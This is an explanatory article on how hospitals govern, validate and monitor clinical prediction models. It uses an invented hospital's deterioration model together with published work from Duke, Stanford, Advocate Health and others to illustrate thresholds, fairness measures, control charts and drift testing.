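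The opposite danger is that everyone leaves the work to someone else. Suppose one person responsible for a model has a 50% chance of noticing a fault within a month. Three people who each check independently and just as carefully would have an 88% chance between them. But if each checks less carefully because the other two are there, and their individual chance falls to 10%, their combined chance is only 27%. Three people do better than one only if each person's chance stays above about 21%. Even then, someone who notices the fault may assume that another person has already reported it.

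In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a 2025 interview study, participants said that institutions generally gave monitoring too little emphasis, and most used ad hoc methods. A chief medical informatics officer recalled that nobody there had monitored anything about five years earlier, so they started by deciding to check at least once a year. These accounts are consistent with a lack of clear responsibility, but a hospital with one clearly responsible person and no money for analysts would have the same problem.

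The 74% may also be partly due to the question covering all of a hospital's models together. A hospital would tick two boxes if its finance department evaluated the billing model and a committee evaluated the sepsis model. Each model would then have only one group responsible for it, so there would be no second group as a backup, but also no confusion about who was responsible.

The easiest way to find out who is responsible for a model would be to ask the ward manager, the committee chair and the IT department separately who would act if it failed. If all three name the same person, the hospital has a working arrangement, regardless of how many formal requirements it meets. If each names one of the others, there is a gap in responsibility. Records of past faults would be stronger evidence, particularly the time between the first sign of trouble and the repair, and who ordered it. A hospital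 could also run a drill by removing an input from a monitored test copy of a model and timing how long it takes someone to respond.

Researchers could also use the AHA's data to compare evaluation rates at hospitals that named one accountable group and hospitals that named several. The result would be hard to interpret, since large health systems probably have both more committees and more analysts. Respondents who tick every box would also report both more accountable groups and more evaluation, making it look as if one led to the other.

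The survey had no question about who could change a model or switch it off. A committee may be accountable for evaluating a model that only the vendor can repair. Answers to the American Hospital Association's 2026 questionnaire won't show who is responsible for predictive models either, because it asks who is accountable for evaluating "AI models", a term that now includes generative AI. A hospital could tick the committee box even if its committee reviews only note-writing software.

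### The model inventory

These people can look after only the models they know about. Joyce and colleagues therefore call a central, searchable inventory of clinical AI tools essential. It should record what each tool is for, who should use it and under what conditions, and who in the organisation is accountable for it. Many health systems already keep inventories, with details such as each model's version, inputs, approval status and known risks.

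The table shows what an entry might look like for the invented hospital's deterioration model. It also includes the alert threshold and where the model runs.

| Field | Entry | When someone needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and users | Warns nurses and doctors on adult wards | The children's ward asks to use the model |
| Inputs | Vital signs, lactate and other laboratory results, nursing assessments | The laboratory changes a code |
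| Version and threshold | Version 3, alert above 65 | A reviewer asks why a patient got no alert |
| Supplier and location | EHR vendor, inside the hospital's EHR | The vendor announces an update |
| Owners | A senior ward nurse and an EHR analyst | Alerts stop arriving at night |
| Approval and last check | Approved in March, checked in September | The committee plans its reviews |

With this list, the laboratory manager could search for "lactate" before changing the code and warn the owners of every model that uses it.

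The entries go out of date unless someone maintains them. Joyce and colleagues recommend reassigning responsibility when staff change jobs. If the analyst in the table leaves and nobody updates the entry, the hospital will have nobody to call about the model, even though the table still lists an owner.

A hospital also needs an inventory to answer the survey accurately, because it can't say that it has evaluated "most" of its models unless it knows how many it has. If it knows of 20 models and has checked 15 of them, but has ten more that nobody has listed, it will report having checked most of its models when it has checked only half. The AHA's 2026 questionnaire has no questions about how many models a hospital runs or whether it keeps an inventory, so researchers won't be able to correct for this.

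People outside the hospital may also want the list. The study of equity and governance mentions an inquiry by California's attorney general into racial bias in healthcare algorithms. A hospital that doesn't know which algorithms it uses can't fully answer such an inquiry.

### Models that arrive without a decision

In all three of Kashyap's types, someone in the hospital notices a need and then looks for a model. Some models arrive without this step. For example, an update to a hospital's existing scheduling software might add a score for how likely each patient is to miss an appointment, and clerks might start double-booking patients with high scores. Because nobody requested a model or signed a new contract, the committee would not have received a proposal, and nobody would have asked which patients would end up waiting.

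Digital Health Insights warned in 2026 that committees see the clinical tools people submit to them but not the AI features that switch on inside dozens of products already under contract. Another of its articles quotes a report's warning that AI can start running "without a discrete procurement or onboarding event", for instance through an automatic update. Even a formal request may not reveal the AI, because the people requesting a product often don't know it contains any, a health system leader told Becker's Hospital Review for *How health systems are tackling the rise of ‘shadow AI’*. These warnings come from people in the field, and none includes a count of such models.

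An inventory that lists only what the committee has approved will miss all of them. IT staff therefore need to compare it with the scores and alerts that are actually active in the EHR, although this won't find a model that runs inside separate scheduling or billing software. For those, the hospital depends largely on its vendors. Joyce and colleagues advise asking vendors to disclose updates, particularly ones that add AI, and say that a change to a tool may call for a new review. UCI Health in California runs its own "second pass" even on algorithms that come embedded in its EHR, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?*

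A hospital that finds an unexpected update may not be able to refuse it. The 2022 paper *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists matters on which health systems still lacked policies or guidance. These include what customers should expect when a vendor updates a proprietary model, how much of the updating they should be able to do themselves, and how to tell clinicians that a model has changed.

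Research projects can also bypass the committee, since a model may start as a study and gradually become part of care. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (2022) describes how one large health system closes this gap. Its AI committee works with the research ethics board so that every AI application counts either as research or as a clinical tool under the committee's control. The paper adds that the health system probably could not have justified the committee if it had not already had a number of models that needed oversight. A committee that starts this way inherits models it never approved, so its first inventory has to include existing models as well as new proposals.

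## Local checks before a model goes live

Once a committee knows about a model, it has to decide whether staff may use it. Three American health systems have published the steps they follow. Duke Health in North Carolina began adding models to its process in January 2021 and was managing 52 when Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) described the process in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment*. Stanford Health Care puts every proposed AI system through a FURM assessment (for "fair, useful and reliable AI models"), which Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Standing on FURM ground*. Advocate Health, a large system in the southeastern and midwestern US, uses FAIR-AI, which Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) set out in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*.

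A full approval process starts with someone stating what the model is for and how much harm it could do. Analysts then test it on the records of the hospital's past patients, choose a threshold that creates a manageable workload for staff, and compare results between groups of patients. Next, the model runs silently, without showing staff its output. A few staff then use it before everyone does. The three health systems differ in which steps a model can skip and in who decides.

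### What the model is for

At Advocate Health, every tool needs a "business owner", who must be a clinical leader if the tool is clinical. The owner fills in a form with the problem to solve, the intended use, the expected benefits, the worst that could happen and any evidence of how well the tool works. A data scientist then goes through ten screening questions, and a tool that raises no concerns counts as low risk. About half of the tools reviewed so far have been low risk. One question is whether the tool supports the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease. A yes leads to an in-depth review, so a deterioration model can't count as low risk.

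Simple scoring systems are exempt if users can reasonably judge them for themselves. The National Early Warning Score would presumably be exempt, since a nurse can add up its points by hand. But checking the sum doesn't show the nurse how many patients the score misses.

Stanford's reviewers draw a diagram of the planned workflow, marking each point where a score would lead to an action. They also interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives. Among other things, they ask who takes responsibility for the model's performance and whether people can switch it off.

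This step matters because a model can pass its accuracy test and still go unused, as happened at the University of California San Diego even after several months of encouragement. The university's AI committee examined Epic's model for unplanned readmissions within 30 days, for which Epic reported AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.74. On San Diego's own data, the AUROC was 0.73. Baxter, Bass and Sitapati (2020), in *Barriers to Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Model for Unplanned Readmissions*, concluded that the model outperformed LACE+, the readmission score that case managers already used, which had an AUROC range of 0.63 to 0.69. They give no LACE+ result for San Diego's own patients, so that comparison is weaker than it looks.

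The researchers interviewed 15 people to find out why. Some didn't know the model was live, though it could have helped with their work. Some doctors thought their own judgment of their patients' risks was more accurate than a score. Case managers had recently trained their staff on particular LACE+ cutoffs and didn't want to retrain them. Inpatient pharmacists had built their own score because the others included nothing about medicines. Nurses already phoned every patient after discharge, so a score could affect only who got extra help.

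San Diego's committee had shown that the model could rank patients, but nobody had settled which decision it would change. One suggestion was to show the new score in a column next to LACE+, with the same colour coding. That would avoid retraining staff, though they worried about what to do when the two scores conflicted.

### Testing on the hospital's past patients

For a retrospective validation, analysts run the model on records of past admissions and calculate its sensitivity, PPV and calibration. They first have to define the outcome, and differing definitions largely explained the dispute over the first Epic sepsis model. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes how UW Health in Wisconsin requires the evaluation to use its own production data and has clinicians review whether the outcome suits the intended use. The measures also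 include the alarm rate and the number of work-ups for each case detected, which give ward managers a better idea of the workload than an AUROC does.

Duke adds a chart review, in which someone reads the records of a small, representative group of patients. The reader might find that a patient labelled in the data as having sepsis was only dehydrated, or that the model's alert came after a doctor had noted a suspected infection. Project teams also report on data flow, data quality and missing values, according to a 2024 draft of Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint*, a form for models on its fast track.

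Advocate Health lets a tool skip local validation if there is enough evidence from other sites, or if its development data are very similar to the local data, as can happen with radiology images. A tool that meets neither condition counts as high risk and goes to the governance committee. Exemptions should be rare for models that use EHR data, since the first Epic sepsis model performed so differently from one hospital to another.

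### Fitting the threshold to the staff

The invented hospital's deterioration model flags 1,000 patients a year, 250 of whom deteriorate. Suppose a response team is meant to assess every flagged patient but has time for only two a day, or 730 a year. If the team takes alerts in the order they arrive, it reaches about 183 of the 250 flagged patients who deteriorate, which is 37% of all 500 patients who deteriorate.

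If the hospital raises the threshold so that the model flags only 700 patients, 210 of whom deteriorate, the model's sensitivity falls from 50% to 42%. But the team can now assess everyone it flags, so it reaches 210 patients who are about to deteriorate, up from 183. An analyst who looked only at past records would have preferred the lower threshold.

Real alerts bunch together, so the team would still fall behind on some days, which a yearly average doesn't show. Stanford uses a simulation program, APLUS, to estimate how much good a workflow would do given the model's accuracy, the staff's capacity and the value of each outcome. For a model that predicts readmissions, the outcome could be how many days a patient spends in hospital in the six months after discharge. For one that screens for heart attacks in the emergency department, it could be how long patients wait to be seen.

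### Comparing groups of patients

The false positive rate is the share of patients without the event whom the model flagged. The AHA survey's example of a check for bias is comparing this rate between groups. The table uses the original threshold and splits the invented hospital's 10,000 patients by whether they need an interpreter.

| | No interpreter needed | Interpreter needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,000 | 2,000 |
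| Deteriorated | 400 | 100 |
| Flagged, and deteriorated | 220 | 30 |
| Flagged, but did not deteriorate | 600 | 150 |
| False positive rate | 600 ÷ 7,600 = 7.9% | 150 ÷ 1,900 = 7.9% |
| Sensitivity | 220 ÷ 400 = 55% | 30 ÷ 100 = 30% |
| PPV | 220 ÷ 820 = 27% | 30 ÷ 180 = 17% |

The model misses 70% of the deteriorating patients who need an interpreter and 45% of the others. The false positive rates are identical, so a hospital that compared only those could truthfully report that it had checked for bias and found none. The difference in missed patients could arise if nurses record fewer symptoms for patients they can't easily talk to, which makes the sick ones look healthier in the data. If the model's sensitivity had been 55% in both groups, it would have flagged 25 more deteriorating patients.

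Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% confidence interval around the 30% runs from about 22% to 40%. A small hospital may have too few cases in each group to tell whether a difference is due to chance.

The hospital could lower the alert threshold for patients who need an interpreter. It would then catch more deteriorations among them but also send more false alerts, so their false positive rate would no longer match that of other patients. Recording symptoms better could both catch more deteriorations and reduce false alerts, but it takes longer.

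*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) lists several other measures of fairness. Equal opportunity means equal sensitivity, predictive parity means equal PPV, and demographic parity means that the model flags the same share of each group. The invented model flags 10% of one group and 9% of the other, so it nearly achieves demographic parity, but it fails on the other two measures. When one group has the event more often than another, no realistic model can have equal false positive rates, equal sensitivity and equal PPV together. A committee therefore has to choose the measure that best reflects the harm. When a model is used to direct help to patients, missed patients usually matter most, which favours comparing sensitivity. When a clinic uses a model to double-book appointments, the people harmed are those wrongly predicted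 not to attend, which favours comparing false positive rates.

Some bias won't show up in such a table. Stanford's reviewers assessed a model meant to prevent unplanned emergency visits by cancer patients. Its developers had trained it on patients who came to the emergency department, so it could direct help towards people who readily seek care. A patient who was just as ill but stayed at home would be counted as having no event, so a low score for that patient would look correct.

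Committees that find a bias also have little evidence on how to fix it. Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of ways to reduce bias, and although 85% reported success, none had tested the result in real clinical care. A hospital that adjusts a model to reduce bias should repeat the comparison on live data.

### Running silently, then with a few users

Gadhoumi and colleagues, many of them at Duke, describe three phases that follow Duke's work on past data. The first is a silent run. The second is an effectiveness evaluation, in which a small group of users gets the scores and the team compares the model's performance and uptake with an existing standard. The last is general deployment, with regular monitoring.

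Stanford's reviewers plan the silent run to check whether the program handles its inputs and outputs correctly, whether both look as they did in past data, and whether either changes during the run. The run is worth doing even for a model that tested well on past data, because the model can perform differently on live data. Corbin and colleagues found this when they ran 12 models silently at Stanford.

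Silent runs have no agreed length. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes that such trials vary widely and lack formal guidance. The right length depends on what the hospital wants to learn. An empty laboratory field can show up on the first day, but measuring sensitivity takes much longer because the invented hospital has only about 42 deteriorations a month. If the model flagged half of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 64% after one month and from about 44% to 56% after six.

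If the model works, waiting those six months means that nobody sees the alerts for about 125 patients it correctly flags. A committee might reasonably wait only a few weeks, to find broken connections, and get a more precise estimate during the limited launch. But once staff act on the alerts, they may prevent some of the events that the analysts are trying to count.

Stanford calls the next stage a "loud" deployment. Staff act on the scores for a set period, sometimes with patients or wards assigned at random, and the team measures what staff do and what happens to patients. With a limited launch like this, San Diego's committee could have learned within weeks which teams' case managers were ignoring the readmission score.

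Before clinical use, teams on Duke's fast track prepare training materials, screenshots of what users will see and a fact sheet about the model. They also propose how often to monitor it and what would lead them to update or retire it. Agreeing early on when to update or retire a model makes sense because, by the time its performance declines, its users may depend on it and its developers may want to defend it. The committee can also require approval from a research ethics board before anyone uses the model in care.

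### Who decides

| | Duke Health | Stanford Health Care | Advocate Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Team registers the model | Reviewers define the problem and draw the workflow | Business owner fills in a form |
| Test on past data | In the development phase | Reviewers set out how to do it | Some tools can skip local validation |
| Silent run | A phase of its own | Part of the evaluation plan | No fixed step |
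| Limited launch | A small group of users | "Loud" deployment for a set period | The committee can order a pilot |
| Decision | Oversight committee | Executives recommend, and the IT organisation approves | Data scientist and business owner, or the committee if the risk is high |

A committee and three subcommittees review and approve models at Duke, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. The subcommittees cover regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring. The committee members listed in Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* include the chief health information officer, a university lawyer, the head of the research ethics board and nursing leaders.

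At Stanford, a committee of hospital and medical school leaders meets monthly to read the reports and recommend which projects should go ahead. The IT organisation then approves projects and allocates staff and money. Each project that gets far enough also needs three named people responsible for the clinical workflow, the budget and the computing.

Money seems to influence these decisions strongly. Callahan and colleagues write that a project doesn't have to pay for itself, but of the first six they assessed, none of the three that needed outside funding had advanced. One of those three was a model for hospital-acquired sepsis. The two projects that advanced were a screening tool for narrowed leg arteries and a tool that improves medical documentation and coding. They cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to integrate one model into a workflow. In the first year, that is about $1,300 per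 patient for the heart attack screen, which would affect 150 patients a year, and less than $6 per patient for the coding tool, which would affect 35,000. A hospital that ranks projects by cost per patient will tend to favour common problems over rare, serious ones.

Advocate Health's process is faster because a committee sees only high-risk tools, which it approves, sends to a pilot or research study, or rejects. For everything else, a data scientist and the business owner agree on the risk level, with other experts if needed. This is a weakness because the business owner wants the tool, supplies the evidence and helps judge it. The two can also change the screening answers after discussion, so that a tool that needed an in-depth review becomes a low-risk one. Wells and colleagues say that staff who screen requests must have the power to reject those without adequate documentation, but this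 helps only if a junior data scientist can safely refuse a senior doctor.

### Which hospitals check locally

Duke, Stanford and Advocate Health are large organisations with their own data scientists. In the 2023 AHA survey, Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they had developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a multi-hospital system (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*).

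Hospitals that build their own models are more likely to report a local evaluation, partly because a team that trains a model on its hospital's records will normally test it on those records too. A hospital that buys a model has to decide to run a separate evaluation, and needs staff who can extract the data. Local checks are therefore more likely to be missing where they matter most, because hospitals that only buy models usually know least about the patients in the training data.

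Nong and colleagues suggest that hospitals might not evaluate models thoroughly because evaluation costs money and takes technical skill, and hospitals have no financial incentive to do it. Some may also underestimate the possible harm or think that nobody requires them to check. These are the researchers' explanations, not answers from the hospitals.

Everson and colleagues' December 2025 paper in *JAMA Network Open* suggests that attitudes matter as well as resources. Hospitals that evaluated their predictive models most thoroughly adopted generative AI more cautiously. If thorough evaluation only reflected money and staff, one might expect them to have adopted it faster. The reviews may have slowed them down, or cautious managers may both check their models and wait before buying new tools. A survey can't separate these explanations.

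### Whether administrative models need less checking

Hospitals that predicted inpatient risk were more likely to evaluate models locally than those that used models for outpatients or billing. There is a reasonable case for checking inpatient models first, since analysts have limited time and a missed sepsis case can kill within hours, while a hospital can usually correct a wrong bill. UW Health's committee reviews models that predict length of stay and bed capacity, which many hospitals would call administrative, but not models with no clear connection to care, such as one that predicts whether a patient will pay.

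But people may be less likely to catch an administrative error. A doctor who gets a false sepsis alert can examine the patient and dismiss it, whereas a patient whose appointment the clinic has double-booked doesn't know a score exists and may blame the long wait on a busy day. Administrative models can also affect many more people. Stanford's coding tool would affect about 13 times as many patients a year as the sepsis model it assessed, and the reviewers warned that it could increase billing and raise patients' own costs. Even a payment model affects care if the hospital uses it to decide who must pay a deposit before an operation.

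Advocate Health gives every tool that supports billing or coding decisions an in-depth review. The tool becomes high risk if its output enters a patient's permanent record or goes to a third party without a person checking it. Scheduling does not trigger an in-depth review by itself, so a model that predicts missed appointments would get one only if it raised concern under another question, such as the one about decisions in areas where groups already have unequal access to care.

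How much checking a model needs should depend on what staff do with its output and whether anyone would notice a mistake. A program that suggests codes to a human coder may need only a check of a sample of its suggestions. A model that leads clerks to double-book patients needs its performance compared between patient groups, mainly by false positive rate.

### Whether every hospital should repeat the work

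Local validation means many hospitals test the same product. Stanford's team aims to complete one stage of an assessment a month while working on two at a time, so each stage takes about two months. If the 95 organisations that used version 2 of Epic's sepsis model in August 2025 had each spent two months testing it, the total would be nearly 16 years. Hospitals don't repeat a drug trial before they prescribe the drug, so it seems wasteful to ask them to repeat tests of software.

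Unlike a pill, which contains the same ingredients everywhere, a model depends on each hospital's data. Someone at each site has to match the model's inputs to local data fields, and laboratories vary in how long they take to file results. Even a perfect study of version 2 at Emory would have produced the wrong threshold for Michigan.

Hospitals could share some of the work, though. One careful team could find out for all of them how a vendor defined sepsis and whether antibiotic orders feed into the score. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have proposed a national network of laboratories to test healthcare AI, which could investigate such questions. Each hospital would still check its own inputs, number of alerts and patient groups. It can do much of this during a silent run, which adds little engineering work because the hospital has to connect the model to its live data before launch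 anyway.

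## Monitoring a model in use

After a model goes live, an engineer can learn within minutes that the scoring program has crashed, but it may take a year to learn that a working program has stopped helping patients. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care divides monitoring into three parts. System integrity covers whether the program runs without errors and whether changes to other hospital software affect it. Performance covers whether the model stays accurate as care and data change, and impact covers whether clinicians and patients still benefit.

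### What analysts can watch, and how soon

| What analysts watch | How soon they can know | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime and errors | Minutes | A program that runs on empty or outdated data |
| Missing inputs, delays and the spread of scores | Hours to days | A change in what the same inputs mean for a patient's risk |
| Sensitivity, PPV and calibration | Days to months | Whether anyone acts on the scores |
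| Clinicians' responses to alerts | Weeks to months | Whether responding helps patients |
| Patient outcomes | Months to years | Which part of the process caused a change |

Analysts can't measure a model's accuracy until outcomes are recorded. For the models that Kopanitsa followed, a transfer to intensive care typically appeared in the data after one to three days, a sepsis diagnosis after three to 14 days, and a confirmed outpatient diagnosis after two to eight weeks. Analysts then have to collect enough outcomes, which takes months at a hospital the size of the invented hospital, as it does in a silent run.

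Hospitals can detect some signs of trouble before outcomes are known. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a model at a US academic medical centre that predicts whether cancer patients will visit the emergency department within 30 days. The team checks "leading" indicators before the 30 days are up and "lagging" indicators once the outcomes are known. A sudden rise in missing laboratory results, for example, gives analysts a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the predictions are wrong.

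Problems also stay hidden when a hospital tracks the wrong measure. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a model that predicted readmissions for heart failure. Its AUROC passed the usual standard, but most of the patients it flagged were not readmitted. The oversight committee discovered this only by asking about PPV. A low PPV may be acceptable, depending on the follow-up. If one in five flagged patients is readmitted, a hospital might be willing to phone all of them but not to send a nurse to visit each one.

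### A monitoring plan

Keyes and colleagues recommend that a plan specify what to measure, when to review it, who must act on a change and how. The table shows such a plan for the invented hospital's deterioration model.

| Metric | Schedule | Responsible | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the last completed run | Continuous | EHR analyst on call | After 30 minutes, hide the old scores, tell the wards and restart the program |
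| Share of patients with no lactate result | Daily | EHR analyst | If it doubles, call the laboratory and check the data feed |
| Share of admissions flagged | Weekly | Data analyst | If it is outside the set limits, check the inputs, then the mix of patients |
| Share of alerts followed by a bedside meeting | Monthly | Senior ward nurse | If it is under half, ask staff why and review the threshold |
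| PPV, sensitivity and calibration, overall and by patient group | Every three months | Data analyst | If PPV has fallen by more than five points, review patient records and report to the committee |
| Intensive care transfers and deaths | Yearly | Committee chair | If there is no sign of benefit, change how staff respond or retire the model |

The limits in the last column are judgements, and the hospital has no agreed standard to copy. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 earlier reviews, which consistently recommended monitoring. But the methods, the levels that should trigger action and the actions to take were poorly standardised, and there was little mature evidence from systems in routine care. IHI suggests that hospitals at least set a schedule, specify which metrics people must report and in what format, and decide which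 results would lead to a formal review of whether to keep the tool.

IHI also reports that some organisations make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. The plan above involves all three roles but makes only one of them responsible for each metric, so that nobody can assume a colleague is checking it.

Vanderbilt University has built a monitoring dashboard called VAMOS. According to the university's *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025), it has expandable summaries and a page for each model, to suit users with different needs. The designers say it is hard to support teams spread across a health system as they follow up problems. A hospital with a dashboard still needs the last two columns of the plan.

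### Control charts

The weekly check on flagged admissions can use a control chart, a method from factory quality control. An analyst plots a number over time and draws limits that it should rarely cross unless something has changed. For a share, the limits are

p ± k × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the usual share, n is the number of patients in each period and k sets the width of the limits. The invented hospital admits about 192 patients a week and usually flags 10% of them. The square root is then about 0.022, and with k = 3 the limits are 3.5% and 16.5%.

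If the laboratory changes its code for lactate, the share of patients flagged might fall from 10% to 6%. The value of k determines how soon the analyst notices the drop and how often the chart raises a false alarm.

| | k = 3 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number flagged in a week that triggers a check | Under 7 or over 31 | Under 11 or over 27 |
| Average time between false alarms | 6 years | 6 months |
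| Average time to notice the fall to 6% | 18 weeks | 2.5 weeks |

For a single chart, the narrower limits are clearly better, since they find the fault almost four months sooner and give only two false alarms a year. But a hospital with 20 models and ten charts for each would get about eight false alarms a week with k = 2, and its analysts could develop the same alert fatigue as the nurses. With k = 3, it would get fewer than one a week.

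A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting changes sooner because it combines the evidence from successive weeks. The analyst could start with a running total of zero, add the shortfall whenever the model flags fewer than 17 patients in a week, and subtract the excess whenever it flags more, without letting the total go below zero. A week with 12 flagged patients adds 5, and a week with 19 subtracts 2. If the analyst investigates when the total reaches 20, they will detect the fall to 6% after about four weeks on average, and false alarms will occur less than once in ten years. This total detects only falls, so the hospital would need a second one for rises.

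Both charts rely on the usual share being stable. If sicker patients arrive every winter, the model will correctly flag more of them, and both charts will raise an alarm every January. The plan's daily count of missing results detects an anticipated fault, such as the changed lactate code, sooner than either chart.

### Tests for changed inputs

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should monitor models with formal statistical tests that have a known rate of false alarms. They distinguish three ways in which the data can change:

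- Covariate shift means that the inputs change, but a patient with given inputs has the same risk as before. This could happen when a hospital starts admitting older patients.
- Label shift means that the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look the same as before. Flu does this with the seasons.
- Concept drift means that the same inputs now imply a different risk, for instance because treatment has improved.

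An analyst can look for covariate shift by comparing this month's inputs with those from before the launch. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one option Dolin and colleagues list, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of earlier patients had a lactate below 1.5 and 52% of current patients do, the gap at that value is 12 percentage points.

Whether the test detects this gap as a change depends on the number of patients. With 200 in each group and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detects only gaps above about 14 points, so it would miss this one. With 100,000 in each group, it would detect a gap of 0.6 points, even though a difference that small would hardly affect any patient's score. A large hospital therefore also needs to decide how big a gap matters.

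These tests assume that the values in each period are independent, an assumption that a hospital can easily violate. A model that scores 300 patients every 15 minutes produces 28,800 scores a day, but they come from only 300 people, and most scores are close to the same patient's previous one. An analyst who treats the scores as independent will get far too many false alarms. Using one score per patient, such as the highest, avoids most of this problem.

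Testing more inputs causes more false alarms. If a hospital tested each of the 97 inputs of the eCARTv5 deterioration model every day at a 5% false-alarm rate, it could expect about five false alarms a day. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control the share of false alarms across many tests. Other tests compare all the inputs at once, but they may need far more data to detect a change. The researchers list how to choose between the two approaches as an open problem.

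Analysts can't detect concept drift by testing the inputs alone, because it can occur without any change in the inputs. They also need to know what happened to the patients.

### Testing for lost accuracy with few known outcomes

Some outcomes are expensive to establish. A clinician may have to read a patient's notes to decide whether it was really sepsis, so the hospital can check only a sample. Dolin and colleagues propose a test in which the hospital first chooses τ, the loss of performance it is willing to tolerate. M₀ is the model's performance before launch and M₁ is its performance now. The test starts from the assumption that

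M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

and rejects it only if a statistic calculated from the data exceeds a critical value, c. A higher c means fewer false alarms but more missed problems.

Suppose the deterioration model had a PPV of 25% before launch, and the hospital tolerates a drop of five percentage points. Clinicians read the notes of 100 recently flagged patients. If the true PPV is now 20%, they will find about 20 who deteriorated, with a standard error of four. Setting c at 1.645 standard errors keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5%, so the test raises an alarm only if 13 or fewer of the 100 deteriorated.

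If the true PPV has fallen to 15%, this test has only a 35% chance of detecting it. Setting the alarm threshold at 14 patients instead of 13 increases the chance to 46%, but the false-alarm rate also rises to 8%. Reviewing 400 patients raises the chance of detection to about 80% and keeps false alarms near 5%, but the invented hospital takes almost five months to flag that many. In practice, the test would do slightly worse, because the original 25% is itself an estimate.

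Dolin and colleagues suggest several ways to learn more from a few reviews. One is to choose the patients whose notes would be most informative, such as those for whom the model's predictions are least certain. These patients aren't typical, so the analysts have to correct for the selection before estimating the overall PPV.

Another option is to monitor a substitute for the outcome. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested, in simulated use at two sites of Britain's National Health Service, a platform for monitoring other companies' radiology tools. Besides inputs and outputs, the platform tracked how often people agreed with the software. Agreement can be measured long before a diagnosis is confirmed, but it is hard to interpret because it may rise when the tool improves or when radiologists stop questioning it. The FAMOS team used it to look for the latter.

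### How a helpful alert can make a model look worse

Even when outcomes are recorded perfectly, a model can appear to get worse because clinicians act on its alerts. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment. Staff respond to the alerts with early treatment, which prevents 100 of these deteriorations. The hospital then records 200 deteriorations among the flagged patients, and the model's positive predictive value falls from 30% to 20% although the model has not changed.

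Sensitivity also falls. If another 300 patients deteriorate without being flagged, sensitivity would be 300 ÷ 600, or 50%, without the treatment and 200 ÷ 500, or 40%, with it. Under the monitoring plan, this model would go to the committee because its PPV fell by more than five points, even though the drop occurred because the treatment kept 100 patients from deteriorating.

A failing model can have the same PPV. If a broken feed led the model to flag healthier people and the alerts helped nobody, only 200 of the 1,000 people flagged might deteriorate, which would also give a PPV of 20%. The total number of deteriorations would differ, at 500 with the helpful alerts and 600 with the broken feed, but an unusually healthy winter could also explain a difference like that.

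Feedback can also make a model look better. The Mayo Clinic's "Control Tower" model, which Faust and colleagues (2024) describe, estimates which patients need palliative care by predicting which ones will get a palliative care consultation. If a high score prompts a consultation, the prediction comes true whether or not the patient needed one.

Retraining on such data can harm patients. A new version trained on last year's records would estimate a 20% risk for patients like the 1,000 flagged ones, instead of 30%. If the hospital sends alerts at 25%, these patients would no longer trigger one. Staff would stop treating them early, and 300 would deteriorate instead of 200. The new estimate is wrong because the risk was 20% only when staff were alerted. A later retraining might raise the estimate again, so a hospital that retrains every year could keep switching useful alerts off and on.

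The most direct way to measure a model's positive predictive value (PPV) when alerts change patients' outcomes is to withhold some alerts at random and record which of those patients deteriorate. If a hospital that flags 1,000 patients a year withheld alerts for 10% of them, about 30 of those 100 patients would deteriorate, including ten whom an alert would have protected. The estimated PPV would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 40%, which is too wide to detect a moderate decline. Withholding alerts is easier to justify when nobody has shown that they help, but a research ethics board would probably want to review it.

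Hospitals can estimate how much alerts help without withholding any by comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold, as Gallo and colleagues did at Stanford. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, and making it precise takes a lot of data.

Analysts can also record who received treatment and try to estimate what would have happened without it. This works only if the record contains the reasons for treating. A doctor may treat one patient and not another because the first looks grey and sweaty, which no field in the EHR captures. If analysts count treatment as an event, a prevented deterioration no longer looks like a false alarm, but the model may then learn to predict what doctors do. This was a major problem with the first Epic sepsis model.

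A hospital could instead retrain only on records from before the alerts began. Those records are unaffected by the alerts but get older every year, so the model would miss the changes that made retraining necessary. Kopanitsa recommends relying more on early signals such as missing inputs, which alerts have had less chance to affect, but acknowledges that this doesn't solve the causal problem.

### Four models followed for up to two years

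Kopanitsa, of the Almazov medical research centre in St Petersburg, has published some of the most detailed evidence on how models perform when nobody changes them. The table shows how the four models performed before launch, in the first six months of use and afterwards.

| Model | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| Sepsis in emergency and ward patients | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
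| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
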